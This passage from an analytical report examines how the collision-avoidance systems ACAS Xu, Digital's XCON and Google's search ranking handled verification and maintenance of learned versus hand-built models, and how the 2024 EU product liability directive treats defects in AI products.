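The team tried networks of different depths and widths with three kinds of unit, and trained each version five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units did best. Training them to name the best advisory without estimating all the scores also helped. The team used the whole grid for both training and testing. This would normally be a serious error, because a network can memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but here the aim is to memorise the grid, which contains no new examples.

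| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| States that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in current avionics, and both match their tables at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's learning objectives automatically. One objective concerns how much worse a model might do on unseen inputs, and that gap is zero for a finite grid that has been checked completely.

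The reduction in memory is less impressive than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that the full ACAS X tables need, but HCAS and VCAS are far smaller systems. They also keep only the winning advisory and discard the scores. A fair comparison is with a plain table that does the same, at one byte per state. That table takes about 2.1 MiB for HCAS, less than half the size of the safety net, and about 35 MiB for VCAS, less than a sixth. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would shrink the VCAS safety net to 20 MiB, but a plain table would need roughly the same if it packed two advisories into each byte. The network therefore offers little or no memory advantage on these two systems.

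It might do so at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the operating range in the ACAS Xu standard would need around 1.2 billion states for each part of the problem that they gave to one network, against 53,792 in HCAS. They warn that their figures are a poor guide to the size of a production version. The result would depend mainly on the network's error rate, because only mistakes take up extra storage, and each one takes many bytes.

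An earlier version, from 2021, offered a stronger guarantee over a narrower range. Its designers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the table everywhere inside each box. They added the boxes that failed to the table of mistakes. This method covered the gaps between grid points, but they had to hold both speeds and the time to lost separation constant, and the networks alone took up at least 122 MB.

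### Exact diagrams

Boniol and colleagues, at two French aerospace institutes, dropped the network. Because large regions of the tables contain the same advisory, they stored the tables as binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions with identical parts merged.

Suppose a drone should turn if an intruder is close and is also either ahead or fast. A table needs eight rows, one for each combination of the three conditions. A diagram can cover all eight with three tests. It first checks whether the intruder is close, and if not, the drone does nothing. If the intruder is close, the diagram checks whether it is ahead and, only if it isn't, whether it is fast. A diagram that checks "ahead" first and "close" second needs four tests, because it has to check closeness in two separate places, with different consequences.

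For ACAS Xu, the questions are about binary digits. Each state takes 30 digits, four each for the time and the two speeds and six each for the other three measurements. The team numbered the grid so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit, so neighbouring states tend to share parts of the diagram. A standard program then searched for a good order of questions. For the table that applies after a strong right advisory, this cut the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638.

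The finished diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, or about 12 MB for all five, which is five times as much as the networks and about 1/400 as much as the tables. Part of the saving comes from dropping the scores. But a table that stored only the advisory, in three bits, would still need 34 MB per previous advisory, 12 times as much as the largest diagram. Unlike the safety nets, the diagrams are clearly smaller than such a table.

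The diagrams are also exact at every grid point. The team turned them into a C program, with a few hundred lines that step through the questions and about 1.5 million that store them, and compared its output with every entry in the tables. DO-178C recognises this kind of exhaustive testing as an alternative method of verification where the inputs are few enough. The model can therefore be verified even though nobody could read it.

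Checking a property becomes simple. An engineer writes the property's conditions as another diagram and combines it with the system's diagram to find states that satisfy the conditions but break the rule. If the combined diagram is empty, the property holds in every state. Otherwise, it contains the exceptions. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties this way. Five held on every table, and a sixth held on the only table it applied to. The other four failed on two or three tables each.

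The discrepancy between the networks and the tables they imitate is probably smaller than Boniol and colleagues suggest when they infer that properties proved for the networks are false of the tables. Two of the four properties that failed were originally about the sizes of the scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the team must have checked a reworded version. Katz and colleagues had tested the other two on a single network each, for cases in which the last advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table for those cases satisfies both. They fail only on tables for cases that Katz and colleagues did not test. Still, the reference tables do not always match what engineers wrote down as the system's expected behavior, and somebody has to decide whether the tables or the expectations are wrong.

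On speed, the diagrams come out ahead of the networks.

| Computer | Networks, average (µs) | Diagrams, average (µs) | Diagrams, slowest (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2,640 |
| Four small embedded boards | 72 to 514 | 2.9 to 7.4 | 188 to 5,786 |
| Programmable chip | not tested | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The fastest desktop run for a network took 0.009 microseconds, too short for any ordinary processor to do 13,000 multiplications, so something besides the calculation affected these timings. This hardly matters for the choice of method, because ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, and the slowest result for any method on any board, a network's 16 milliseconds, is less than a sixtieth of that. Steady timing does help certifiers, who have to be sure about the worst case, and the programmable chip had the steadiest timing.

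### What the missing scores cost

Dropping the scores makes both the safety nets and the diagrams smaller, but the scores had two uses. The first was to choose an advisory for positions between grid points. Christensen and colleagues say that the original implementations interpolate, meaning that they blend the scores of neighbouring grid points. Suppose that "clear of conflict" scores 20 and a weak left 8 at 3,000 feet, while at 4,000 feet they score 6 and 9, and that the lowest score wins. For an intruder at 3,600 feet, blending gives 11.6 and 8.6, so the system advises a weak left. A system that stores only advisories must use the nearest point, 4,000 feet, and advises "clear of conflict".

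Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu itself as using the nearest grid point, in which case their diagrams match it everywhere. If Christensen and colleagues are right, the diagrams and the safety nets are exact only on the grid, and a certifier would want to know how often they differ from ACAS Xu between grid points.

The scores are also needed when there are two intruders. Suppose lower scores are better, and a strong left scores 5 for the first intruder and 40 for the second, while a strong right scores 8 and 6. Without the scores, the pilot would get two conflicting answers, left for one intruder and right for the other. With them, the system can choose a strong right, which is nearly as good for the first intruder and far better for the second. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams handle only one intruder. Adding the scores would take about 15 more binary digits and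 make the diagrams much larger.

### What could be certified

The ACAS Xu standard, issued in December 2020 as ED-275 in Europe and DO-386 in the United States, uses tables of scores, while the 45 networks, the safety nets and the diagrams are all research.

EASA's initial limits would bar the first two methods from aircraft. A wrong advisory could turn an aircraft into the intruder's path, and a function whose failure could be catastrophic belongs at level A, where the agency does not yet accept learned components. A safety net contains a network, although it is correct at every grid point, a stronger guarantee than most certified software has. Christensen and colleagues present it as a route to certification, and their argument is good enough that EASA may need to decide whether its limit should apply to a network when someone has checked every output. A binary decision diagram has no learned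 components, so the limit does not apply to it, and its developers could rely on ordinary software evidence.

The case supports the avoidance hypothesis in one respect, since the demand for exact behaviour led researchers to look for an alternative to networks, and they found one. But no manufacturer has yet had to choose between the methods. The networks' only advantage was their small size, and a larger memory would remove it, just as a better conventional method removed the need for the misfire network in Ford's vans. A computer with 8 GB of memory could hold all five tables with their scores. Laptops have had more than that for years, but an avionics maker would also have to get the new computer certified.

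## Maintenance cost alone: configuration rules at Digital Equipment and ranking at Google

Aircraft makers pay both to get software approved and to maintain it, and these costs are hard to separate because a repair may itself need approval. Two systems from the computer industry show the cost of maintenance alone. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, used a program called XCON to work out how to assemble the machines it sold, and Google uses hundreds of programs to rank web pages. Neither system needed official approval before use, and injury suits were unlikely because mistakes usually led to a missing cable or a poor search result.

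### A program with an answer for every cabinet

Digital let customers choose their own parts, so most of its computers were one of a kind. A typical VAX, its main model of the period, had about 90 components. About a fifth of the orders reaching one factory in 1980 were incomplete, and Digital had repeatedly failed to write an ordinary program to check them. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built an expert system to do this, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. He called it R1, and Digital renamed it XCON.

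People wrote all of XCON's rules; the program did not learn them from data. Anyone could read the rules, but that did not make XCON cheap to maintain. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) gives an example in plain English. If XCON is assigning power supplies, a module is already in a cabinet with room for a supply, and no supply is free, then it finds one of the right voltage and adds it to the order.

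In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easily fixed, according to McDermott in *The Formative Years*. Digital put XCON into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon. But from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, orders typed in incorrectly, and cases where XCON had been right.

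Each missing rule meant another rule to write, and XCON grew quickly.

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 |
| 1988 | more than 6,200 |

The first four figures are McDermott's and the last is Neumann's. The 1982 and 1983 figures come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which takes them from a 1984 account by McDermott and a Digital employee.

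In the spring of 1979, McDermott guessed that XCON already had half the knowledge it needed. It had about a third of what it would need by September, and 4 per cent of what it would hold nine years later. Experts could describe the ordinary cases when he asked, but they remembered the exceptions only when they saw XCON get one wrong.

### Twelve rules a day

Digital also had to revise existing rules, because it kept changing its products. Neumann reports that Digital expected about half of the rules to change each year, which for 6,200 rules is roughly 12 every working day. Wright (1993), describing a later configuration program called PROSE, cites a Digital estimate of 40 to 50 per cent and calls the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent XCON's most serious drawback.

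In its first year the group responsible for XCON had 12 people: a manager, three who collected data on components, five who maintained and extended the rules, and three who worked out how other departments should use the program. Each of the five rule-writers needed about three months to become proficient in XCON's programming language. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that the handover from the university took about a year, even with a good deal of help. Digital later trained maintainers through a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

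XCON was a worthwhile investment despite its maintenance cost. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, gives an estimated saving of $25 million a year and an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent by 1986. If that is roughly right, Digital could have employed a hundred maintainers at $100,000 each and still come out $15 million a year ahead. The problem was that each change became harder to make, even while XCON's performance remained satisfactory.

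The reason is that the rules interact. Suppose one rule adds a power supply whenever a module needs power and no supply is free. A second rule has the same conditions plus a full cabinet, and it starts a new cabinet. When the cabinet is full, both rules match, and XCON's language runs the second because its conditions include all of the first's and one more. Digital then begins taking 240-volt orders, and someone adds a third rule, which has the first rule's conditions plus a 240-volt order and adds a 240-volt supply. On a 240-volt order with a full cabinet, the second and third rules both match, but neither's conditions include all of the other's. The language then breaks the tie in other ways, and XCON may try to put a power supply where there is no room for one. The second rule can therefore stop working even though nobody has changed it and every rule still looks correct when read on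 its own.

XCON's programmers dealt with such conflicts by adding conditions solely to make the rules run in a certain order. Neumann reports that they had used so many different tricks over the years that the order had become very hard to follow. Some rules served several situations, so a maintainer could not be sure what a rule was originally for or what changing it would break.

McDermott had already seen the rules become tangled after a single year. In 1980 he and three colleagues rewrote the program in about four person-months, cutting it from 750 rules to 500 even though the new version could do more. They dropped about 150 of the old rules because they were redundant or because one general rule could replace several. He predicted that XCON would need at least one more rewrite.

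Digital developed a new language called RIME for that rewrite. A programmer using RIME assigns each rule to a named subtask and gives the subtask a standard sequence of steps: propose some actions, eliminate the unsuitable ones, carry out the best, then review the result. RIME also provides templates that limit the forms a rule can take. In the power supply example, the check for a full cabinet would go in the elimination step, where it would apply to supplies of any voltage. Neumann considered RIME a partial remedy.

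XCON's readable rules made some work easy. McDermott's team added about 100 rules for customers with special requirements and hardly had to change the existing ones. Readability helped people understand individual rules, but to make a repair they also had to know which other rules it would affect.

### Why Google's engineers built their signals by hand

Google had more data and machine learning expertise than almost any other company, but its engineers said they avoided learned models because such models were hard to maintain. Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive, testified in the US government's antitrust case that Google had long declined to use AI in its search engine because it believed people should build and understand the ranking systems (reported in Fortune, 2023). Google changed this policy in 2015.

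A fuller explanation became public in 2025, when the court was considering remedies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) is a set of notes from an interview with one of Google's longest-serving ranking engineers. Google ranks pages using signals, numerical measures such as how well a page's words fit the query or how trustworthy its site is. Kim said that almost every signal was "hand-crafted" so that if anything breaks, Google knows what to fix. He said Microsoft had built complex learned systems for its search engine that were hard to repair, and that deep learning had made this worse.

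"Hand-crafted" is a little misleading, because data still shapes most of the signals. Engineers take clicks, page content and ratings by human assessors, and fit a curve to them by regression. Only in the extreme case do they choose the numbers by eye. Kim mentioned the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Suppose x is the number of seconds that visitors typically spend on a page before returning to the search results, with m = 20 and k = 0.2. A page where visitors spend 10 seconds scores 0.12, and one where they spend 30 scores 0.88. Someone then notices that good weather pages score badly, because a visitor can read a forecast in ten seconds. The engineer changes only m, setting it to 10 for weather queries, and those pages now score 0.5.

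Google then adds the signals together. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), it combines the logarithms of over 100 raw signals into a smaller number of top-level signals. During the interview, Nayak opened an internal debugging window that listed each of the ten results with its total score and its score on every top-level signal. The window could also compare any two results.

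One of Nayak's examples was an embarrassing one, in which Google reportedly returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for a query asking whether the Holocaust happened. With invented numbers, the comparison might have looked like this:

| Signal | History museum | Denier's page |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the query | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Clicks | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Quality of the site | 1.5 | 1.1 |
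| Total | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The engineer can see that the denier's page matches the wording of the question better and that its low quality reduces its total too little. If the engineer steepens the quality curve so that such a site scores 0.6, the page's total falls to 5.2. This also reorders results for other queries, so the engineer has to test it widely, but the query and click scores stay the same.

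Google also designs each signal to be monotonic. Equifax imposed the same constraint on its credit-scoring network, citing the law on reason codes. Google has no applicants to whom it must explain decisions, so its choice suggests that at least some lenders would have wanted monotonic models without the law.

### What Google added, and when

RankBrain, which helps interpret queries, was the first learned component that Google named publicly. It went live in 2015 and soon handled a very large fraction of searches. In March 2016 Paul Haahr, a senior ranking engineer, told a conference that Google did not fully understand RankBrain, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Paul Haahr* (2016) reported. The next component, DeepRank, was built on BERT, a language model that Google began using in search in 2019. A third, RankEmbed, converts the query and each page into lists of numbers and ranks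 pages by how closely their lists match the query's. It is very fast and works well on common queries, but can do badly on rare ones.

Google limited the role of these models. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* summarises his testimony that machine learning begins only after other signals have reduced the pages to several hundred. Google also found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled its traditional signals, and that combining the two kinds of signal gave better results than before. Kim described a later system, eDeepRank, as an attempt to make a language model's judgement more transparent by splitting it into components. This is close to the adaptation hypothesis, with engineers in place of regulators.

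The interview notes need some caution because Kim and Nayak were talking to Google's lawyers and an expert witness while the government was asking the court to make Google share data with competitors. Google wanted to show that rivals could use the data to copy years of careful work, and an account of hand-made curves helped that argument. In 2023 Google had stressed the opposite, that machine learning had made user data less important. The two positions can be reconciled, because Kim was counting signals and not measuring their influence, and a few learned signals may decide the order of many results.

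Still, Haahr's remark came four years before the government sued, and it fits what Kim said later. There is therefore fairly good evidence that engineers' need to find faults delayed learned ranking at Google. It is harder to say how much accuracy Google gave up, since the learned models available before 2015 were much weaker than those that followed. Nayak also said that Google was redesigning search from the ground up with a larger role for language models, and was weighing the computing time required, among other factors.

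### Advertising, where Google learned early

Google ranked advertisements with machine learning while it was still building its search signals by hand. To auction advertising space, Google needs the probability that someone will click. An advertisement with a bid of $2 a click and a 1 per cent chance of a click is worth 2 cents each time it appears, while one with a bid of 50 cents and a 5 per cent chance is worth 2.5 cents. An error in the probability costs money at once. *Ad Click Prediction*, a 2013 paper by McMahan, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the system. It was a logistic regression, the method lenders use for scorecards, but it had an enormous number of inputs and kept learning from new clicks. Court slides from the U.S. Department of Justice show that models trained on user data to predict clicks and sales were still central to the auctions in 2025.

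Maintenance alone cannot explain why Google treated these two similar tasks differently, because engineers needed to debug both systems. The tasks also differ in what counts as success. Google earns money when someone clicks an advertisement, so clicks are the right thing for a model to predict. In search, according to Nayak, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can manipulate them and because they are a poor guide to whether a user was satisfied. Advertising, where Google adopted machine learning early, also had plentiful and prompt feedback, as card fraud and lending did.

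### Changing anything changes everything

In 2015, the year RankBrain went live, D. Sculley and other Google engineers published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, the best-known account of what learned systems cost to maintain. Sculley had also worked on the advertising model. Technical debt is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Sculley and colleagues argued that learned systems have all the debts of ordinary software and some of their own, which are harder to notice because they arise from the data rather than the code.

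The main one is entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a model estimates how relevant a page is from two noisy measures, links (x₁) and clicks (x₂). Relevance varies from page to page with a variance of 1, and each measure equals relevance plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The weights that give the smallest average error are then

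score = (x₁ + x₂) / 3

Now the team responsible for links removes some spam, which cuts the noise in x₁ to a variance of ¼. After retraining, the best weights give

score = (4x₁ + x₂) / 6

The weight on clicks has halved, from ⅓ to ⅙, although nobody changed the click data. The score of a page with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3 therefore falls from 1.0 to 0.5. If another program hides pages that score below 0.8, it will hide this one, and the page's owner will complain to a team that has changed nothing. If nobody retrains the model, its weights will be wrong for the cleaner data.

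Entanglement occurs even in this model, which has only two weights, both readable. It is worse in a large network because far more weights can change and nobody can look up which ones did. Google's ranking signals avoid much of this entanglement because engineers fit them separately and then add them. Sculley and colleagues recommended separating models in a similar way where the task allows it.

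A second kind of debt comes from corrections. Say a model overestimates by 10 for mobile users, and a team in a hurry trains a small second model to subtract 10. If someone later fixes the first model, the combined estimate will be 10 too low. Improving the first model can therefore make the whole system worse until someone retrains the second.

A third maintenance cost arises when programs depend on data their owners do not control. An internal Google talk, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) put in evidence, provides an example. The speaker explained that a great many ranking systems, from the older signals to RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank, were built on logs of what users did, and that systems developed this way spread to advertising and YouTube. The speaker then asked the staff who managed the logs to remember the ranking team's needs. Keeping fewer logs could have damaged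 products in several departments, and both hand-built and learned signals would have suffered.

Sculley and colleagues argued from experience and did not measure what any of these debts cost. XCON is a useful check on their argument because its rules were entangled without any learning. When a programmer added the 240-volt rule in the example above, a rule about full cabinets stopped working. Staff can change one of Google's signals and predict what the others will do, but they increasingly could not do this with XCON's rules, which suggests that serviceability depends heavily on this ability.

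### Upkeep when a program can do the rewriting

AI agents now translate very large programs from one programming language to another in days or months. This weakens an old argument against hand-written logic, that it grows until it is too expensive to tidy up. McDermott's team produced about 125 rewritten rules per person-month. At that rate, rewriting all 6,200 would have taken about 50 person-months. With an agent, it might now take a few weeks of one engineer's time.

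However, a translation is unusually easy to check because the old program gives the right answer for any input, as the collision-avoidance tables do. An agent can run both versions and correct every difference. The yearly changes to XCON had no such source of right answers to check against. When Digital launched a new disk drive, the information about which cabinet it fitted was in an engineer's head or an unfinished manual. An agent could have written the rule in seconds, but only after somebody gave it that information.

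The division of work at Digital gives a rough idea of the possible saving. Five of the first 12 staff wrote rules. Even if agents had done all of their work, Digital would still have needed people to collect component data, deal with the factories and judge whether a reported fault was real. Two of the five kinds of problem report concerned the rules, and at the 1980 rate these problems affected about 16 orders in every 100. The others came from bad data, typing mistakes and misunderstandings.

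Agents could also shift the balance between readable and opaque models. An agent can trace a wrong search result through a hundred separate signals, much as Nayak did in his debugging window, and suggest which curve to change. It can't explain a large network's output from its weights any better than an engineer can, but it can run the retraining experiments and compare the results overnight, which makes the opaque model cheaper to maintain too. Agents may also write so much code that the staff responsible no longer understand it, leaving the firm with a conventional program as hard to follow as Toyota's throttle software.

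Fast translations are good evidence of how much work a single rewrite takes. Evidence about upkeep takes years to collect, because a program has to stay in use while products and staff change. XCON's first rewrite also went well, but within seven years the program was again so hard to change that Digital was designing a new language for it.

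## The European liability rules of December 2026 and American suits over AI products

XCON's mistakes cost Digital money but hurt nobody, and for decades most software companies had little reason to think about product liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will give them one by making software developers strictly liable for defects, as saw makers already are. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market or go into use after 8 December 2026. The 1985 law still governs older products, so courts will apply both for years.

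### Software becomes a product

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, but the Directive's definition now includes it. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text that went forward for adoption, add that software counts whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a saw maker who builds an open-source network into a saw is liable for the network's defects.

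Merely using AI does not seem to make a firm a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reaches this conclusion about a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. However, the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and first use in the course of business can be enough for the rules to apply. A private hospital that trains its own network to read scans could therefore be liable as its manufacturer even if it never sells a copy.

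The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. It does not cover financial loss alone, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Someone refused a loan because of a faulty neural network therefore cannot claim under the Directive and has to rely on credit and data protection law.

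Under the European rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is closer to the American consumer-expectations test than to the risk-utility test, because the victim does not have to propose a better design. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and courts must allow for users' foreseeable lapses of concentration, which would help plaintiffs in a case like *Benavides v. Tesla*.

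Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. Suppose a table saw's camera network triggers a brake that saves 95 of every 100 hands that come too close. The other five people can argue that the brake failed at its only purpose. A rival's saw with no brake injures all 100, but under the Directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The firm that adopts a brake may therefore be more exposed to liability than its rivals, unless courts decide that buyers are now entitled to expect one. This is the reverse of the fear that Osorio attributed to the toolmakers.

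### Updates and learning after the sale

Makers can still escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The EU Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the maker's control. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The Directive does not oblige anyone to issue them, but a maker who could have fixed a dangerous fault and didn't may have to pay for the harm. If the maker offered the update and the victim negligently failed to install it, a court can reduce or refuse the award.

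Freezing a model therefore doesn't make its maker immune from liability. If a new kind of work glove becomes common in 2029 and a saw's frozen network can't recognise it, the maker is expected to keep the saw safe for as long as it controls the software. Letting the model keep learning doesn't remove liability either, because according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

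Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the clock, and the European Union says that an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. Unless safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it raises the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment. This gives makers a reason to plan their updates in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans do for medical devices.

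### What the victim must prove

The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the new rules help her get evidence from the maker. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a file of 40 million weights.

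Five rebuttable presumptions then come into play.

| What the victim establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker did not disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
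| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for learned models. It applies when, even after disclosure, the victim faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity". The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. Their example of a complex causal link is one that the victim could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The victim has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove it.

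Suppose a hobby woodworker in Germany buys a saw in 2027 with a camera network meant to stop the blade before it cuts her. Her hand slips while she is wearing a dark glove, the blade keeps turning, and she loses a finger. Medical records and the damaged glove make her claim plausible, so the court orders the maker to hand over the saw's log and test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the saw was defective.

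The maker complies, and the log shows that the network gave her hand a score just below the threshold for braking, but nobody can tell from the weights why. Her lawyer might call this an obvious malfunction, while the maker would reply that no detector catches every hand. The test results help her more. The network missed 3 of 1,500 bare hands (0.2 per cent) and 18 of 300 hands in dark gloves (6 per cent), so it was 30 times as likely to miss a gloved hand. She can now argue that a defect is likely without explaining the weights. If the court agrees and finds that proving more would be excessively difficult, it presumes a defect. A lost finger is a typical result of a brake that fails to fire, so the court will probably presume the causal link too.

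The maker can rebut either presumption. It could dispute the defect by producing better tests. By the clean-trial formula, 299 gloved hands in a row without a miss would be good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The court would still have to decide whether a product with a 1 per cent failure rate is as safe as the public may expect, and the Directive gives no figure.

The maker could use the saw's stored video to dispute causation. Suppose the log shows that she had turned the brake off with a bypass key to cut damp timber. The maker runs the same version of the network on the same frames, and it detects her hand in time. The weakness with gloves was real but did not cause this injury, though she may now argue that the bypass key was a defect. The maker can offer either kind of rebuttal without a readable network, but it must have kept the test records, the video and the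 exact version in use. If the saw had adjusted its own weights every day, the second kind would be impossible unless it had also saved a copy of them.

### Whether the Directive penalises opacity

Some lawyers think the last presumption penalizes opaque models. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 commentary by the law firm Jones Day, reports that Sweden, for instance, interprets the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof. The firm expects that makers of AI products, medicines and medical devices will have to prove safety in court before a victim has proved any defect.

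This reading goes further than the text. The victim must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the recitals state that the aim is to ease the burden of proof without reversing it. A chatbot's maker would not have to disprove a claim merely because its model is opaque.

The condition also concerns how hard the case is to prove, and a readable model can be very hard to analyse. Someone harmed by Caruana's readmissions model, with its thousands of readable terms, or by Toyota's hand-written throttle software might satisfy it. Someone harmed by a new medicine might too, since the recitals also mention the link between a drug and an illness.

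Conversely, the maker of an opaque model may avoid the presumption if it has good records. After the maker discloses its evidence, the court judges how difficult the defect is to prove. If the test results show how often the brake fails, and for whom, the maker can argue that an ordinary expert could use them to prove or disprove the defect. This argument helps only a maker whose results are favourable. The woodworker, for example, could probably have won from the glove figures without any presumption.

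Invented numbers can illustrate the change from the old law. Suppose 100 people sue over a brake controlled by an opaque model, and the brake was defective in 40 of the cases. Under the 1985 rules, perhaps only 10 of the 40 could prove the defect, so opacity protected the maker. Under the new rules, all 40 may win, along with 20 others whose claims look likely but are mistaken. If the maker's records let it rebut 15 of those 20, it loses 45 cases instead of 60. If the brake instead used a points table simple enough for an expert to check by hand, the maker would lose only the 40 valid cases. On these figures, opacity makes the maker lose 20 more cases if its records are poor and 5 more if they are good.

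The Directive therefore removes much of an advantage that opaque models had and adds a modest penalty, most of which makers can avoid by keeping good records. This supports the adaptation hypothesis more than the avoidance hypothesis, although no court has applied the rules yet and judges may interpret "likely" generously. Makers can't use contracts to exclude this liability to victims. Jones Day reports that insurers are already adjusting their premiums and conditions for the greater risk, so the rules may affect some firms before anyone sues them.

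### Defects that nobody could have found

A maker can also avoid liability under the development risk defence, by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. Developers often cannot foresee how a neural network will fail, but their own ignorance is not enough to establish the defence.

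For an opaque model, the defence depends on whether anyone could have found the failure, which is much easier than explaining it. Perhaps nobody knows why the saw's network misses dark gloves, but anyone with a camera and a box of gloves could discover that it does. The defence would suit a fault that appears only in a rare combination of conditions that no known test would have reached. But under the recitals, the defence depends on what could be discovered at any time while the maker controls the product, so if researchers in 2029 publish a way to find such faults, a maker who can still send updates may lose the defence.

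Countries may remove the defence in two ways. They can keep existing laws that do so if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also pass new ones, but only for specific kinds of product and for reasons of public interest, and they must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A country could do this for self-driving cars, for example, if it could justify the choice. In August 2026, Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reported that most of the published laws and drafts kept the defence.

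| Country | Progress by August 2026 | Development risk defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Law adopted | Kept, with limits for medicines |
| Croatia | Law adopted | Kept |
| Germany | Bill published | Kept, except for genetically engineered products |
| Sweden | Bill published | Kept |
| Finland | Bill published | Not available, as before |

The exceptions for Hungary and Germany come from Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from June.

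### National laws at the deadline

A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Lithuania had adopted its law by August. Germany's parliament passed a law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent its draft to parliament only on 23 October, and on 4 December there was still no government bill.

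Faegre Drinker's survey listed 13 other states that had taken no meaningful public steps, including France, Spain and Poland. Jones Day counted a Polish draft in the same month, however, and Lithuania and Cyprus have taken steps since. Some of the 13 will probably miss the deadline. The Commission usually responds with a letter of formal notice that gives the government two months to reply, as it did in September over other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Meanwhile, a victim in a late country generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company and has to use the old national law.

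Countries are supposed to adopt the same rules, but the drafts differ on points that matter for AI. Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from the last presumption, so a victim there might need to show only that proof is difficult. Proof about a neural network is almost always difficult, so courts there could apply the presumption routinely. Denmark's draft would let courts order a maker to compile new documents from existing information, such as a table of failures by type of glove, while Finland's would let them order changes only to how existing evidence is presented. Lawyers expect victims who can choose where to sue to pick countries whose rules favour them.

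The public records that the Directive requires should eventually show which reading prevails. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, whereas American settlements leave no such record. The Commission must also report on how the law is working by 9 December 2030.

### A withdrawn directive and a delayed Act

The European Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people sue over AI under national fault rules, where the victim must prove carelessness. Those rules can cover harms outside product liability, such as discrimination by a hiring program. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify European law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

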